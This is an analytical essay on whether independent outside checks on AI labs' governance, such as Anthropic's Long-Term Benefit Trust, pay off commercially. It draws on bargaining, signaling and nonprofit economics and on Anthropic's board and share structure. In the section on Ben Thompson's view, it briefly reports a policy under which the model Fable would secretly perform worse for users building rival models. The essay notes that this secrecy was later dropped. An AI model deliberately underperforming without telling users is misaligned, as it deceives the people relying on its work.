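# Checked governance as a competitive advantage for AI developers

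## What checked governance is and why it might pay

Under checked governance, people independent of a company's founders and executives can block or reverse its major decisions. The main US developers of the most capable AI models are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google; Meta; and the AI division of the rocket company SpaceX. At most of them, the founders have the last word on what to build and when to release it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, people outside management also hold some formal power.

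One view is that checked governance is good for business, because a lab with real outside checks will win more customers, get on better with governments, hire better people and bargain harder than a lab without them. Investors usually treat it instead as a cost that a company bears for the public's sake.

### Why outside checks look like a cost

One worry is that checked governance slows releases. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that a company gains a clear economic advantage from time on the market with the best model. But safety researchers grow more confident in a model the longer they test it, so an outsider who can insist on more testing can cost the company sales. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar complaint about the company's own safety work. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) reported, he described "an incredible amount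 of commercial pressure" and said that this work made it harder to bear.

The other worry is that checked governance may make it harder to raise capital. Venture capitalists tell founders to innovate on the product and leave the structure of the business alone, and OpenAI became their cautionary example in November 2023. Its directors, who had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and put a valuation of more than $80 billion at risk. Altman returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture investors and OpenAI's own staff. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School have since written about "Ben & Jerry's risk", named after the ice-cream maker that has fought publicly with its parent company, Unilever. Fortune (2026) counts only three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. By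 then, one had failed spectacularly, another had been through a major crisis, and the third had just filed to go public.

Three companies are too few to establish a rule, and most claims about how investors will react are only predictions. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's legal form might lead some investors to discount the stock. Analysts at PitchBook (2026) scored the company's governance at 8.0 before Anthropic published its share prospectus, but thought the score could land anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5 afterwards, the widest range on their scorecard. However, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) put the total that Anthropic has raised at $141 billion, and most of it came after the company set up its outside trust. Investors may have liked the trust, ignored it or judged it too weak to worry about, but they still put money in.

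### The counter-thesis and the "race to the top"

The best-known statement of the opposite view comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and then its policy chief, in Perrigo's 2024 profile of the company, *Inside Anthropic*. Clark described Anthropic's essential bet: "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money". In Kahn (2025), *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, Amodei similarly described "synergies" between safety research and the models that businesses want to buy. *Making AI systems you can rely on*, on Anthropic's website, goes a little further, calling building trustworthy systems a collective responsibility and adding "and the market agrees".

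Anthropic connects this to a larger claim, the "race to the top". A cautious lab must first stay at the frontier, because rivals won't copy a company that customers ignore, and then adopt a safety practice that those rivals lack. The main example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules on what safeguards and approvals its more capable models require. If customers, recruits or officials reward the practice, rivals adopt it to stay competitive, and governments eventually turn it into law. Amodei presents this as a way out of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by taking risks although all would do better if none did.

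Some of this has happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published policies similar to Anthropic's. But Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, points out that all three labs faced similar regulatory pressure and may have written similar documents independently. Dubach also doubts that rivals will keep copying a company that now competes with them for every large contract, and thinks safety will most likely end up as a handicap for Anthropic.

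If the race to the top succeeds, every lab adopts the practice and the first mover loses its competitive advantage. A lasting advantage has to rest on something rivals cannot or will not copy. Checked governance is a plausible candidate, since founders with a majority of the votes seldom give up that control voluntarily.

Clark and Amodei's claim concerns safer technology, not governance. When Anthropic announced its trust, it described public benefit and commercial success as "often strongly synergistic", but it also wrote that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The trust was meant for extreme events. Clark's bet could pay off without changing the value of outside checks.

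### Who controls the labs

The main alternative to checked governance is founder control, in which the founders hold enough votes to decide most matters, whatever their share of the equity, usually by keeping a class of stock with extra votes. Founder control has its own business case. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The founders who can insist on keeping control are probably also those with the best prospects, so the gap is little evidence of what control itself does. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that investors in general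 punish founders for keeping power.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Israel called this form "a flexibility, not a mandate". It makes it harder for shareholders to sue directors who put safety before profit, but Israel knew of no way for the public to sue directors who put profit before safety. The form gives directors more discretion but gives no outsider a veto, so it is not checked governance on its own.

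A binding commitment is a promise the company would find hard or impossible to abandon because someone else can enforce it. A clause in a customer's contract can be a binding commitment, but a policy that the company can rewrite on its own website is not.

The five American developers differ a good deal on these measures:

- At Anthropic, trustees with no financial stake elect a majority of the board, while a single share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).
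- At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the for-profit company, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025.
- At Google, the co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes in the parent company, Alphabet.
- At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes.
- At SpaceX, which absorbed the AI company xAI in early 2026, Elon Musk does.

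Two companies have something that might count as an outside check, and one of them also has founder control. Any comparison of checked and unchecked labs therefore rests on very few cases.

### Four claimed advantages

Suppose a hospital chooses Claude over a cheaper model. The trust deserves some of the credit only if the hospital worries about a risk that the trustees can affect, such as a rushed release. The trustees' powers must also change how Anthropic handles that risk, or at least make its promises more believable. Someone at the hospital has to know this and give it more weight than price and performance. Kahn's reporting supports the first condition. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed for closer ties with Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure. But Kahn attributes some of that security to training methods and filters,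 which a founder-controlled lab could also adopt. Kahn also attributes much of Claude's success with businesses to its skill at coding and its distribution through Amazon's cloud service. An outside check can also put buyers off. During the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic's clients and investors pressed Israel to say whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic.

Government officials may reasonably suspect the motives of a company that warns about its own product and then asks for regulation. In 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of playing up threats to obtain rules that it was best placed to meet. Trustees who own no stock could help if officials know about them, conclude that the warnings are sincere and respond with contracts or lighter scrutiny. That response depends more on politics than on governance, because officials who believe a company is sincere may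 still not want a cautious supplier. Kahn found that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had alienated policymakers in the Trump administration.

The claim about staff starts from a shortage of people who can do frontier research, some of whom care a great deal about safety. For governance to attract them, they have to look at who can overrule the executives, believe that those people would do so under pressure, and care enough to turn down a better offer. Their work then has to improve something the company sells. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", joined Anthropic the same month. This move fits the thesis in one respect, but on paper he left the stronger check for the weaker one. OpenAI's nonprofit board had recently shown that it could fire a chief executive, while Anthropic's trust then elected only one of five directors, and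 even its appointees owed duties to stockholders. Leike's complaint was about priorities and culture. Some people in the field do look at structure and are unimpressed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum popular with the AI-safety community, argues that Anthropic's arrangements are unlikely to hold up under real pressure and that recruits should treat it as a normal frontier lab.

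Checked governance might help a company in negotiations by letting it refuse a demand on the truthful grounds that it lacks the power to agree. This works only if the outside check covers the matter in dispute, the other side believes that the outsiders will hold firm, and the other side would rather have a deal without the concession than no deal. Anthropic's trust does poorly on the first condition because the company does not expect it to affect ordinary commercial strategy. Using the check this way also conflicts with the need to reassure investors, since a check mild enough to reassure them gives the company little excuse to refuse their demands. Israel reassured investors in 2023 by insisting that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic, in part because directors chosen by the trust still owe duties to stockholders.

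### Structure, commitment and reputation

A company's governance structure, its published commitments and its reputation for safety can each change without the others, though people who discuss these advantages often treat them as one thing. The structure determines who can overrule whom. A commitment is a statement of what the company will do, which may or may not be binding. The reputation is what other people believe about the company's safety.

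Events at Anthropic in early 2026 show that a company's governance structure, its commitments and its public standing can change independently. The company replaced its flagship safety pledge with a non-binding framework that, in words Dubach quotes, "can and will change". At around the same time, it refused demands from the Pentagon to loosen its limits on military use of Claude. Its app then rose to the top of Apple's download chart, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, which relays a report by Axios. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust stayed in place throughout, while its safety commitment weakened and its public standing seems to have improved. A download chart is a crude measure of standing, and publicity alone could have lifted the app, but the trust seems an unlikely cause of the improvement.

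The attribution test is whether the same benefit would have appeared at a company with the same products and reputation but no outside check. One example is Anthropic's decision in the summer of 2022 to hold back the first version of Claude. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Perrigo writes that the delay likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. But many people in the AI-safety community saw the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of money, and gave Amodei's later warnings more weight than those of other executives. Amodei made the decision himself, and no outsider forced it. An early version of the trust appeared in the company's 2021 investment documents, but it was not due to elect a director until 2023. A founder with full control and the same convictions could have made the same choice and won the same respect.

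The test is strict, perhaps too strict. If the trust is part of the reason people regard Anthropic as safe, comparing Anthropic with an equally well-regarded company leaves out some of the trust's effect. It is fairer to also ask whether the reputation would have formed and lasted without the trust. That is harder to answer, because the founders' convictions may have produced both.

### Thompson's rival reading

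In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), the business analyst Ben Thompson attributes Anthropic's effectiveness entirely to those convictions. He was writing that June, days after a US export-control order had forced the company to withdraw its two newest models. He has some sympathy for cynics who call Anthropic's warnings marketing, but thinks they miss that the company means what it says.

The argument starts with the risk that models become interchangeable. To avoid this, a lab needs direct contact with users and the data their work generates. Two recent Anthropic policies fit that commercial need rather well, and Anthropic gave a safety rationale for each. With its new models, it began retaining all user data for 30 days, saying this helps prevent misuse. It also announced that its model Fable would perform worse, without telling users, when people used it to develop competing frontier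 models. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic soon dropped the secrecy, and Fable now hands such requests to an older model and tells the user.

Thompson thinks the rationales work because people at Anthropic believe them. Because of that belief, they can justify one self-interested decision after another, and the company avoids the internal conflict that Thompson blames for OpenAI losing its lead and much of its talent. Researchers can build what they regard as a world-changing machine while still being people who worry about it. Thompson sees "perfect alignment between talent and mission and business", and compares Anthropic to Apple, which has always presented its self-serving choices as good for users, often correctly.

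Thompson's reading of the company's motives is hard to test, because a sincere company, a cynical one, and one that no longer examines its motives could all be expected to adopt a policy that has a safety rationale and also makes money. Safety and profit also align less perfectly than Thompson claims, if holding back Claude in 2022 really cost billions. But the argument matters a good deal for the four claimed advantages, because it explains at least two of them, customers and staff, without trustees. Sincere founders with all the votes would do just as well. A benefit therefore counts against Thompson's argument only if it depends on someone else being able to tell the founders no. Thompson admits to fearing the result, in which people who are sure they know what humanity needs control a technology that might come to rival the power of states. An outside check would be worth most to the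 public in that situation, but it would have to constrain the company.

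## Economic theory: when limiting one's own options pays

Thompson's sincere founders would do the right thing without an outside check, but their sincerity is enough only if other people can recognize it and the founders can hold out against a determined customer or investor. Economists have studied both problems since the 1950s, mostly using house buyers, job applicants and nursing homes as examples. Their models show how a company can gain by giving up a choice, and how easily it can lose that gain.

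### Tying one's hands in a negotiation

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Thomas Schelling, then an economist at Yale, discussed negotiations in which more for one side means less for the other. He later made the essay a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

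Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In a house sale, there is usually a range of prices that both sides would accept rather than walk away. If each knows the other's limit, then at any price in that range, at least one side knows that the other would have conceded more. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would go higher. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

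Another of Schelling's examples closely resembles checked governance. A buyer is acting for a board that has authorized him to spend at most $16,000, and the directors cannot meet again for several months. He has no authority to offer more, so the seller gains nothing by pressing him. Schelling saw the same tactic when American diplomats negotiated within limits set by Congress, and when union leaders stirred up their members before wage talks until the leaders could no longer settle for less.

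Giving up control over a decision can also protect people from threats. Some trucks carry signs warning that the driver does not control the alarm and locks, and banks put time locks on their vaults. Nobody gains by threatening a driver who cannot open the truck. Similarly, a chief executive who could not release a model without the trustees' approval would be a poor target for anyone who wanted it released early.

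The tactic can fail in several ways. If the seller does not know about the bet, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. If both sides commit at the same time to prices that don't match, there is no sale, although both wanted one. The seller can also offer the person who holds the bet a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, so that the holder collects nothing. Schelling concluded that most contracts of this kind only move the negotiation to a third party, in the hope that this person is harder to reach or has less reason to give in.

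He imagined firms that would hold such commitments as a business and depend for their income on a reputation for never renegotiating. The trustees of a single AI lab have no such business to protect, though their legal duties and personal reputations give them other reasons to hold firm. A customer or investor who cannot sway the executives will probably try the trustees next.

Loopholes also weaken a commitment if the other side can see them. Schelling therefore recommended leaving as little room for judgment as possible. That advice is hard to follow in AI safety, where rules often have to leave room for judgment because nobody knows exactly what the next model will be able to do.

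*Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling misrepresented the confrontations over Cuba and Vietnam that he used as examples, because he relied on microeconomics and a parochial American view of the Cold War. This criticism matters most for labs that negotiate with governments, since officials may turn down a good deal for political reasons. Schelling acknowledged that an angry home seller might refuse to sell out of spite.

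### A bargaining example with a restricted product

Schelling's house buyer limits the price he can pay. An outside check at an AI lab is more likely to limit what the lab may sell or how customers may use it, which changes what the lab can gain.

Suppose a deal with a lab would be worth 9 to a buyer without restrictions, but is worth 7 because an outside check rules out certain uses of the lab's model. If the best rival offer is worth 5, the buyer may complain about the restriction but will still sign. A lab that was free to drop the restriction might have given in to the complaint.

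If the best rival offer is worth 8, the buyer leaves. A lab without the check could have kept this buyer by dropping the restriction, since its unrestricted offer is worth 9, so the committed lab loses the sale because of the check. It can count on keeping the buyer only while every rival offer is worth less than 7. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to loosen its limits on military use put the Pentagon in this buyer's position.

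Even when the buyer stays, the check can reduce the lab's revenue by keeping the restriction in place. With the rival offer at 5, the lab can raise its price by up to 2 before the buyer leaves. Without the restriction, it could raise the price by up to 4. The lab therefore gives up as much as 2 in revenue, which is good business only if the restriction is worth at least that much to it in some other way, for instance because it prevents a scandal or keeps employees who would otherwise quit.

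The lab also has to know its rivals' offers fairly well when it commits. A check that suits a lab with the best model may drive customers away a year later, when competitors have caught up, and the lab may be unable to remove the check.

### Promises to the other side

The commitments discussed so far work against the other party, but Schelling also considered commitments that the other party wants. Textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of a corporation. It is a privilege because nobody would lend money to a company, or sign a contract with one, if the company could break its word without consequences.

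The buyer's bet works as a bargaining commitment only if the seller of the house cannot release him from it, whereas a promise to a customer is most useful when the customer can enforce or waive it. Outside trustees therefore reassure a customer rather indirectly. They can enforce the company's mission as they understand it, but the customer cannot make them act. A contract clause gives the customer more control, provided that a court can tell whether the lab has kept it.

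That condition often isn't met. Schelling noted that when nobody can observe whether a party has kept its promise, the bargain has to rest on something observable, as when an employer pays a salesman for sales rather than effort. A customer would struggle to prove in court that a lab had tested a model less carefully than it should have, so the customer needs some other sign of how careful the lab is.

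### Signals that a careless company won't copy

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence studied a similar problem, in which employers cannot tell how productive an applicant is until some time after hiring. Applicants can try to show their productivity by getting an education. Spence's central condition was that the signal must be easier for productive people to acquire than for unproductive people. Otherwise everyone faces the same choice and makes the same decision, so the employer learns nothing.

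In his main example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, in money and effort, and it doesn't raise anyone's productivity. The employer pays 2 to applicants with at least a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else.

Reaching that level raises a worker's wage by 1. The less productive workers won't do it if it takes more than one unit, because the cost then exceeds the raise. The more productive workers will if it takes less than two. Any requirement between one and two units therefore separates the groups perfectly, and the employer's experience confirms the rule. A requirement of 1.9 units sorts people no better than one of 1.1 and wastes more of the productive workers' time and money.

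The equivalent for an AI company is a costly signal, an act that shows the company is careful because it would cost a careless company much more. Suppose that being believed careful is worth 5 to a company, and that it can promise to let outsiders delay any release that fails a safety test. Keeping the promise costs a careful company 2, because its models seldom fail, and a careless company 8, so only the careful company gains from making and keeping it.

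If every lab had to keep its word, the careful lab would make the promise and come out 3 ahead. The careless lab would lose 3, so it would not make the promise. But a careless lab can promise and then cheat. Let q be the probability that someone enforces the promise, and assume that breaking it costs nothing otherwise. The careless lab then expects to pay 8q, and it copies the promise whenever 8q is less than 5. The signal works only if

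q > 5/8 = 0.625.

The careless lab expects to pay 4 when q is 0.5, for a net gain of 1, and 6.4 when q is 0.8, for a net loss of 1.4. Whether the charters of real AI labs come near the threshold where carelessness becomes a net loss depends on who can amend them and who can go to court.

The threshold rises with the reward. If being believed careful becomes worth 7, q has to exceed 0.875. If it becomes worth more than 8, the careless lab copies the promise even when enforcement is certain. A growing market for trustworthy AI would therefore make false promises more tempting, and an unchanged check that once separated the labs could stop doing so.

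A signal can separate careful labs from careless ones and still leave the careful labs worse off than if it had never existed. Without the signal, customers could not tell the labs apart and would value each at the average. If 40% of labs are careless, that average is 60% of 5, or 3, which is also what a careful lab has left after paying for its signal. Careful labs therefore benefit from the signal only if more than 40% of labs are careless. In Spence's example, educated workers can likewise gain from signaling only if they are in the minority.

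A further difficulty in applying the model to AI is that Spence limited it to people who enter the market too seldom to build a reputation for honesty. The leading AI labs are few and famous, and they release models several times a year. The more customers can learn from how those models have behaved, the less a governance signal adds. They might still learn something from an outside check about rare emergencies, which an ordinary record covers poorly. Anthropic designed its trust for such emergencies.

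### When customers cannot judge quality

A signal reveals what a company is already like, but a legal form can also change how the company behaves by changing what its managers gain from cutting corners. Legal scholar Henry Hansmann built the best-known theory of nonprofit business on this idea in 1980. He called the underlying problem contract failure, which occurs when customers cannot compare products, agree on clear terms or check whether they got what they paid for.

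*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) summarizes one of Hansmann's main examples, the nursing home. Residents are often too frail to judge their care or complain about it, and the insurer that pays has less at stake. A nonprofit can earn profits but cannot distribute them to the people who control it, so they have less reason to skimp on care. Hansmann accepted that nonprofits might be less efficient, but argued that in some markets the reassurance they offered was worth more than the lost efficiency.

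Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, model why even a completely selfish founder may prefer a nonprofit. The founder chooses the legal form, then sells the product at a price that reflects the quality customers expect, and only afterwards decides on the actual quality, which no court can verify. Skimping on quality somewhat harms the founder's reputation or troubles their conscience. A for-profit founder takes the profits in cash, while a nonprofit founder can take them only as perks, such as a better office or shorter hours, which the founder values less than cash.

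In a simple example, customers pay 4 for a product they expect to be good and 2 for one they expect to be poor. The good product costs 2 to make and the poor one 0.5. A founder who skimps loses 1 in reputation, and the founder values perks half as much as cash.

Once customers have paid, a for-profit founder saves 1.5 by skimping on quality and loses only 1 in reputation, so the product will be poor. Customers foresee this and pay only 2. The founder makes a profit of 1.5, or 0.5 after the loss of reputation. A nonprofit founder, who cannot take profits in cash, values the saving of 1.5 at only 0.75, which is less than the loss of reputation, so the product will be good. Customers foresee this too and pay 4, and the profit of 2 is worth 1 to the founder. Giving up the right to take cash therefore doubles the founder's payoff from 0.5 to 1.

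If demand grows until customers will pay 2 more for either product, the nonprofit founder has a profit of 4, worth 2. The for-profit founder makes 3.5, or 2.5 after the loss of reputation, and comes out ahead. Glaeser and Shleifer prove that, in general, nonprofit status becomes less attractive as the business becomes more profitable, and they consider a very profitable firm unlikely to be a nonprofit. On this model, a founder who expects to sell one of the most valuable products in the world has little reason to give up the cash, and a founder who has already given it up has more reason to want it back as profits grow.

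The commitment therefore depends on the founder being unable to convert the firm to a for-profit after collecting the money. Glaeser and Shleifer thought that American law made nonprofit status fairly credible, because the law restricts what a converted firm can do with its profits. They also listed several substitutes for nonprofit status. A company can build a reputation, customers can switch to a competitor, and an independent body can certify quality, as the Gemological Institute of America does for diamonds. They expected to find nonprofits mainly where such substitutes are weak, for example where customers or employees cannot easily leave. A business that can switch AI models in an afternoon therefore needs a lab with soft incentives less than a nursing-home resident needs a nonprofit home.

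The theory fits Anthropic only in part. Hwang and Lund use the company as their opening example of nonprofit enterprise because a charitable trust controls it, but they wrote before the share prospectus showed how much control the founders keep. Anthropic has shareholders, and its founders own stock, so the ban on distributing profits does not apply to the people who run it. The trustees do have soft incentives, but they have no direct say over how carefully anyone tests a model. Still, Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that a board of people who cannot enjoy the profits can strengthen a commitment to quality, and Anthropic's trustees fit that description quite well.

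### Objections to the nonprofit theory

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) rejects the idea that nonprofits are more trustworthy in general. A nonprofit manager who cannot keep the savings from poor quality can still benefit from the easier work. In the example above, if skimping also spared the founder effort worth 0.5, the nonprofit founder would gain 1.25 by skimping and lose only 1, so the product would be poor under either legal form.

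The same article argues that the nonprofit form cannot work as a signal, because untrustworthy providers who are also inefficient give up less by adopting it, which is the opposite of what Spence's condition requires. An outside trust has a similar weakness. Unless someone else can force labs to obey the trust, a lab that expects never to obey it gives up the least by creating it.

Hwang and Lund raise a different objection, that nonprofit foundations control many companies whose products customers can easily judge, such as the brewer Carlsberg, the furniture maker IKEA, and Mahle, a German car parts supplier that is 99.9% foundation-owned. Contract failure cannot explain why these companies do well, and Hansmann has since accepted that his theory does not cover them. Hwang and Lund think a company's purpose can partly replace shareholders by giving managers a direction, motivating employees,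 and giving outsiders a standard to hold the company to. They also think that removing shareholders' control makes a company more stable, because shareholders can push it away from its mission.

Hwang and Lund admit that this kind of success is hard to measure, and one of their own examples is awkward for their argument. When the trust that controls Hershey, the chocolate maker, announced that it might sell its stake, the company's share price rose 25% in a day. The prospect of a takeover tends to raise any company's share price, so the whole rise can't be counted as the cost of the trust's control. But it suggests that investors expected to profit from ending that control.

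### Employees who share the mission

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) formalizes the claim that purpose motivates employees. It studies organizations, such as schools and charities, whose workers care about the mission. When employer and worker want the same thing, the employer needs less performance pay to get the same effort.

In a simple model, a worker chooses effort e, which is the probability that a project succeeds, at a personal cost of e²/2. Success is worth 0.8 to the employer, who can pay a bonus for it. A worker who cares only about money chooses effort equal to the bonus. The employer does best with a bonus of 0.4, which produces a 40% chance of success and an expected profit of 0.16. If the employer instead hires someone who also values success for its own sake, at 0.4, that worker's effort equals the bonus plus 0.4. The best bonus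 falls to 0.2, the chance of success rises to 60%, and the expected profit more than doubles to 0.36.

This model has no outside check. A founder-controlled lab with the same mission and recruits would save just as much on bonuses. A check can matter only if workers doubt that the mission will last. Glaeser and Shleifer describe the problem from the employee's side. People put years into skills or projects that are worth most at one organization, and then depend on its owners not to take advantage of them. A safety researcher who turns down a better-paid job takes that kind of risk. Trustees who could stop the company from abandoning its safety work would reduce that risk, and might let the lab hire the researcher for less.

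Besley and Ghatak also warn that people who chose an organization for its mission may resist changes to it, so matching can entrench conservatism and hostility to innovation. That could be a serious handicap for a company that has to revise its plans every few months. Outside employers also limit the savings on pay. The working-paper version, *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2003), applies the model to workers who choose between mission-driven and ordinary for-profit employers, so pay in one sector affects the other. When rival labs offer very high salaries, a mission-driven lab may have to raise its own, even for people who love the work.

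### When trust becomes an advantage

A company can be trusted without gaining an advantage over its competitors. *Trustworthiness as a Source of Competitive Advantage* (Barney and Hansen, 1994) distinguishes three forms of trust. Weak-form trust exists where neither side could gain much by cheating. It gives a company an advantage only if its competitors waste money on unnecessary safeguards. Semi-strong trust comes from safeguards that make cheating unprofitable. It gives an advantage if some companies are better than others at building those safeguards and their skill is costly to imitate. Strong-form trust comes from a company's own values and holds even where cheating would be profitable.

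Checked governance fits the category of semi-strong trust, while Thompson's account of Anthropic fits strong-form trust. If customers could reliably recognize a company with strong-form trustworthiness, trustees would be an unnecessary expense. The case for an outside check therefore depends on people being unsure about the founders, or about whoever will hold the founders' votes in ten years.

Taken together, the models give four conditions for checked governance to be a competitive advantage:

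- Outsiders can observe the check. The house buyer's bet is useless if the seller has never heard of it. A lab whose promises have a 90% chance of enforcement gains nothing if its customers assume 30%, because at 30% they would expect careless labs to make the same promises.
- Insiders cannot easily undo it. In the signaling example, enforcement has to be likelier than 0.625. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the founder must not be able to convert the firm and keep the profits.
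- The counterparty values it enough. Customers who don't care about hidden quality won't pay extra for a lab with soft incentives, and workers who don't care about the mission won't accept a smaller bonus. In a negotiation, the buyer may dislike the restriction but has to want the deal in spite of it.
- Rivals cannot supply the same thing unrestricted. The buyer with an offer worth 8 leaves the committed lab, however much that buyer respects its trustees.

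The benefit also has to exceed what the check costs the lab.

The four conditions are hard to satisfy together. Making the check harder to undo helps reassure customers, but it makes the lab less able to respond when a rival's offer improves. Publicity helps outsiders observe the check, but it also lets every investor and official see whom to lobby. A lab with by far the best model can accept a strict check because its rivals' offers are poor, but it would also do well without one. This makes the attribution test difficult to apply, because the labs that seem most able to accept checked governance are also the ones whose success is most easily explained by the quality of their models.

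### If every lab adopts the same check

In the signaling example, a lab that stands out for its caution earns 5 because customers think its rivals are careless. If every lab adopts the same check and someone enforces it reliably, customers will think they are all careful. Customers may still be willing to pay for caution, but they can get it from any lab, so competition will push the extra price down while each lab keeps paying for the check.

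If enforcement is weak, careless labs adopt the check too, and customers learn nothing from it. Spence showed that this situation can last. When employers assume that anyone without a certain level of education is unproductive, every applicant may get that education, even though employers no longer learn anything from it. Labs could similarly keep uninformative trusts because the first lab to abolish its trust would look careless.

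Universal adoption makes each lab's position in a negotiation safer. If every lab is under the same restriction, a buyer who wants it removed cannot turn to another lab, and the unrestricted offer worth 8 no longer exists. But rivals can now match the restricted deal worth 7, so no lab can charge much extra for it. The race to the top is meant to produce roughly this result, which would help labs as a group to refuse dangerous requests and might well be good for the public.

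Matching workers to missions is a partial exception, because a lab can benefit from having a different mission from its rivals without being more principled than they are. If one lab's trustees protected safety research and another's protected open publication, each lab could attract people who cared about its cause and spend less on bonuses. The benefit would shrink if the law prescribed a mission for every lab. Hwang and Lund oppose a mandatory corporate purpose because employees are unlikely to find a purpose authentic if the company had to adopt it.

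## How binding the checks at AI labs are

Reading documents can partly test two of the four conditions for a profitable check: that outsiders can observe it and that insiders can't easily undo it. Nobody outside Anthropic could test either one properly until October 26, 2026, when the company filed its share prospectus, a proposed charter, and the agreement that governs its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Less than three weeks earlier, loops (2026) had examined the charter then in force in *Anthropic's corporate structure* and found no way for shareholders to override the trust. The trust agreement, which was still secret, presumably contained one.

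Anthropic had described the trust publicly since 2023. Customers and recruits who considered it in their decisions before October 2026 were therefore relying on the company's own summary.

### Who elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust owns a single Class T share, which carries no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove four directors. Stockholders at large elect the other three. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has had the right to four seats since February 2026, and it kept them when the company went public in November.

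The trust has five seats for trustees. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of the board. They have no share in the company's equity or profits, as Anthropic stressed when Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined them. Neither the founders nor the shareholders can simply appoint friendlier trustees, so the check is quite strong here.

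The trustees' independence matters less if they cannot recognize a dangerous model. Besides Bernanke, the trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a global health organization, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October. Before Stubbs joined, Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, thought the trust covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but had much less expertise on the danger of people losing control of AI. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz still considered the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

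The trustees also have full discretion over only three of their four board seats. If they appoint someone to the fourth, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report that relays TechCrunch's coverage. Under Nasdaq's rules, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which need not keep its executives off that committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to give a committee seat to Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

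The special seat could decide a serious dispute. Suppose the trustees and the founders disagree about the company's direction, and each side's directors vote with the people who elected them. Each side then has three votes. If the seventh director sides with management, the trustees will want a replacement, but the committee can ask the employees to keep the director. This is probably what Mowshowitz means in writing that the founders, together with the employees, can overrule the trust.

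Employees are not impartial. Many own stock, and OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman against the board in 2023. But some of Anthropic's staff joined because of its mission, and they might well side with trustees who accused the founders of abandoning it. The founders could not vote in such a dispute, because only other staff receive the special shares that carry the employees' votes.

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust made up most of the board, but that majority ended when one of them, Jay Kreps, left on May 22. Loops found in October that his seat was still vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. The charter in force at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break any tie, so for at least four months he could have decided a vote against all three of the trust's directors. The trustees could have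 restored the majority by filling the seat, so the delay may mean only that they saw no dispute coming.

### What the founders' share decides

Before the IPO, Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described the plan to give them more as a way to insulate them from outside shareholders. The resulting Class F share belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. It has no claim on profits, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock.

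Holders of ordinary Class A shares split the other 49.9% of the votes. The founders also own many of these shares, about 240 million each according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic has roughly 17 billion shares, at least a third of which carry no votes, so the founders' ordinary shares probably add about 7 percentage points to their share of the vote. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the Class F share would still leave them with a majority.

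Most of the founders must agree on how to vote the share. Otherwise, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares. With all seven founders in place, four can direct 50.1% of the vote, and if only three remained, two could.

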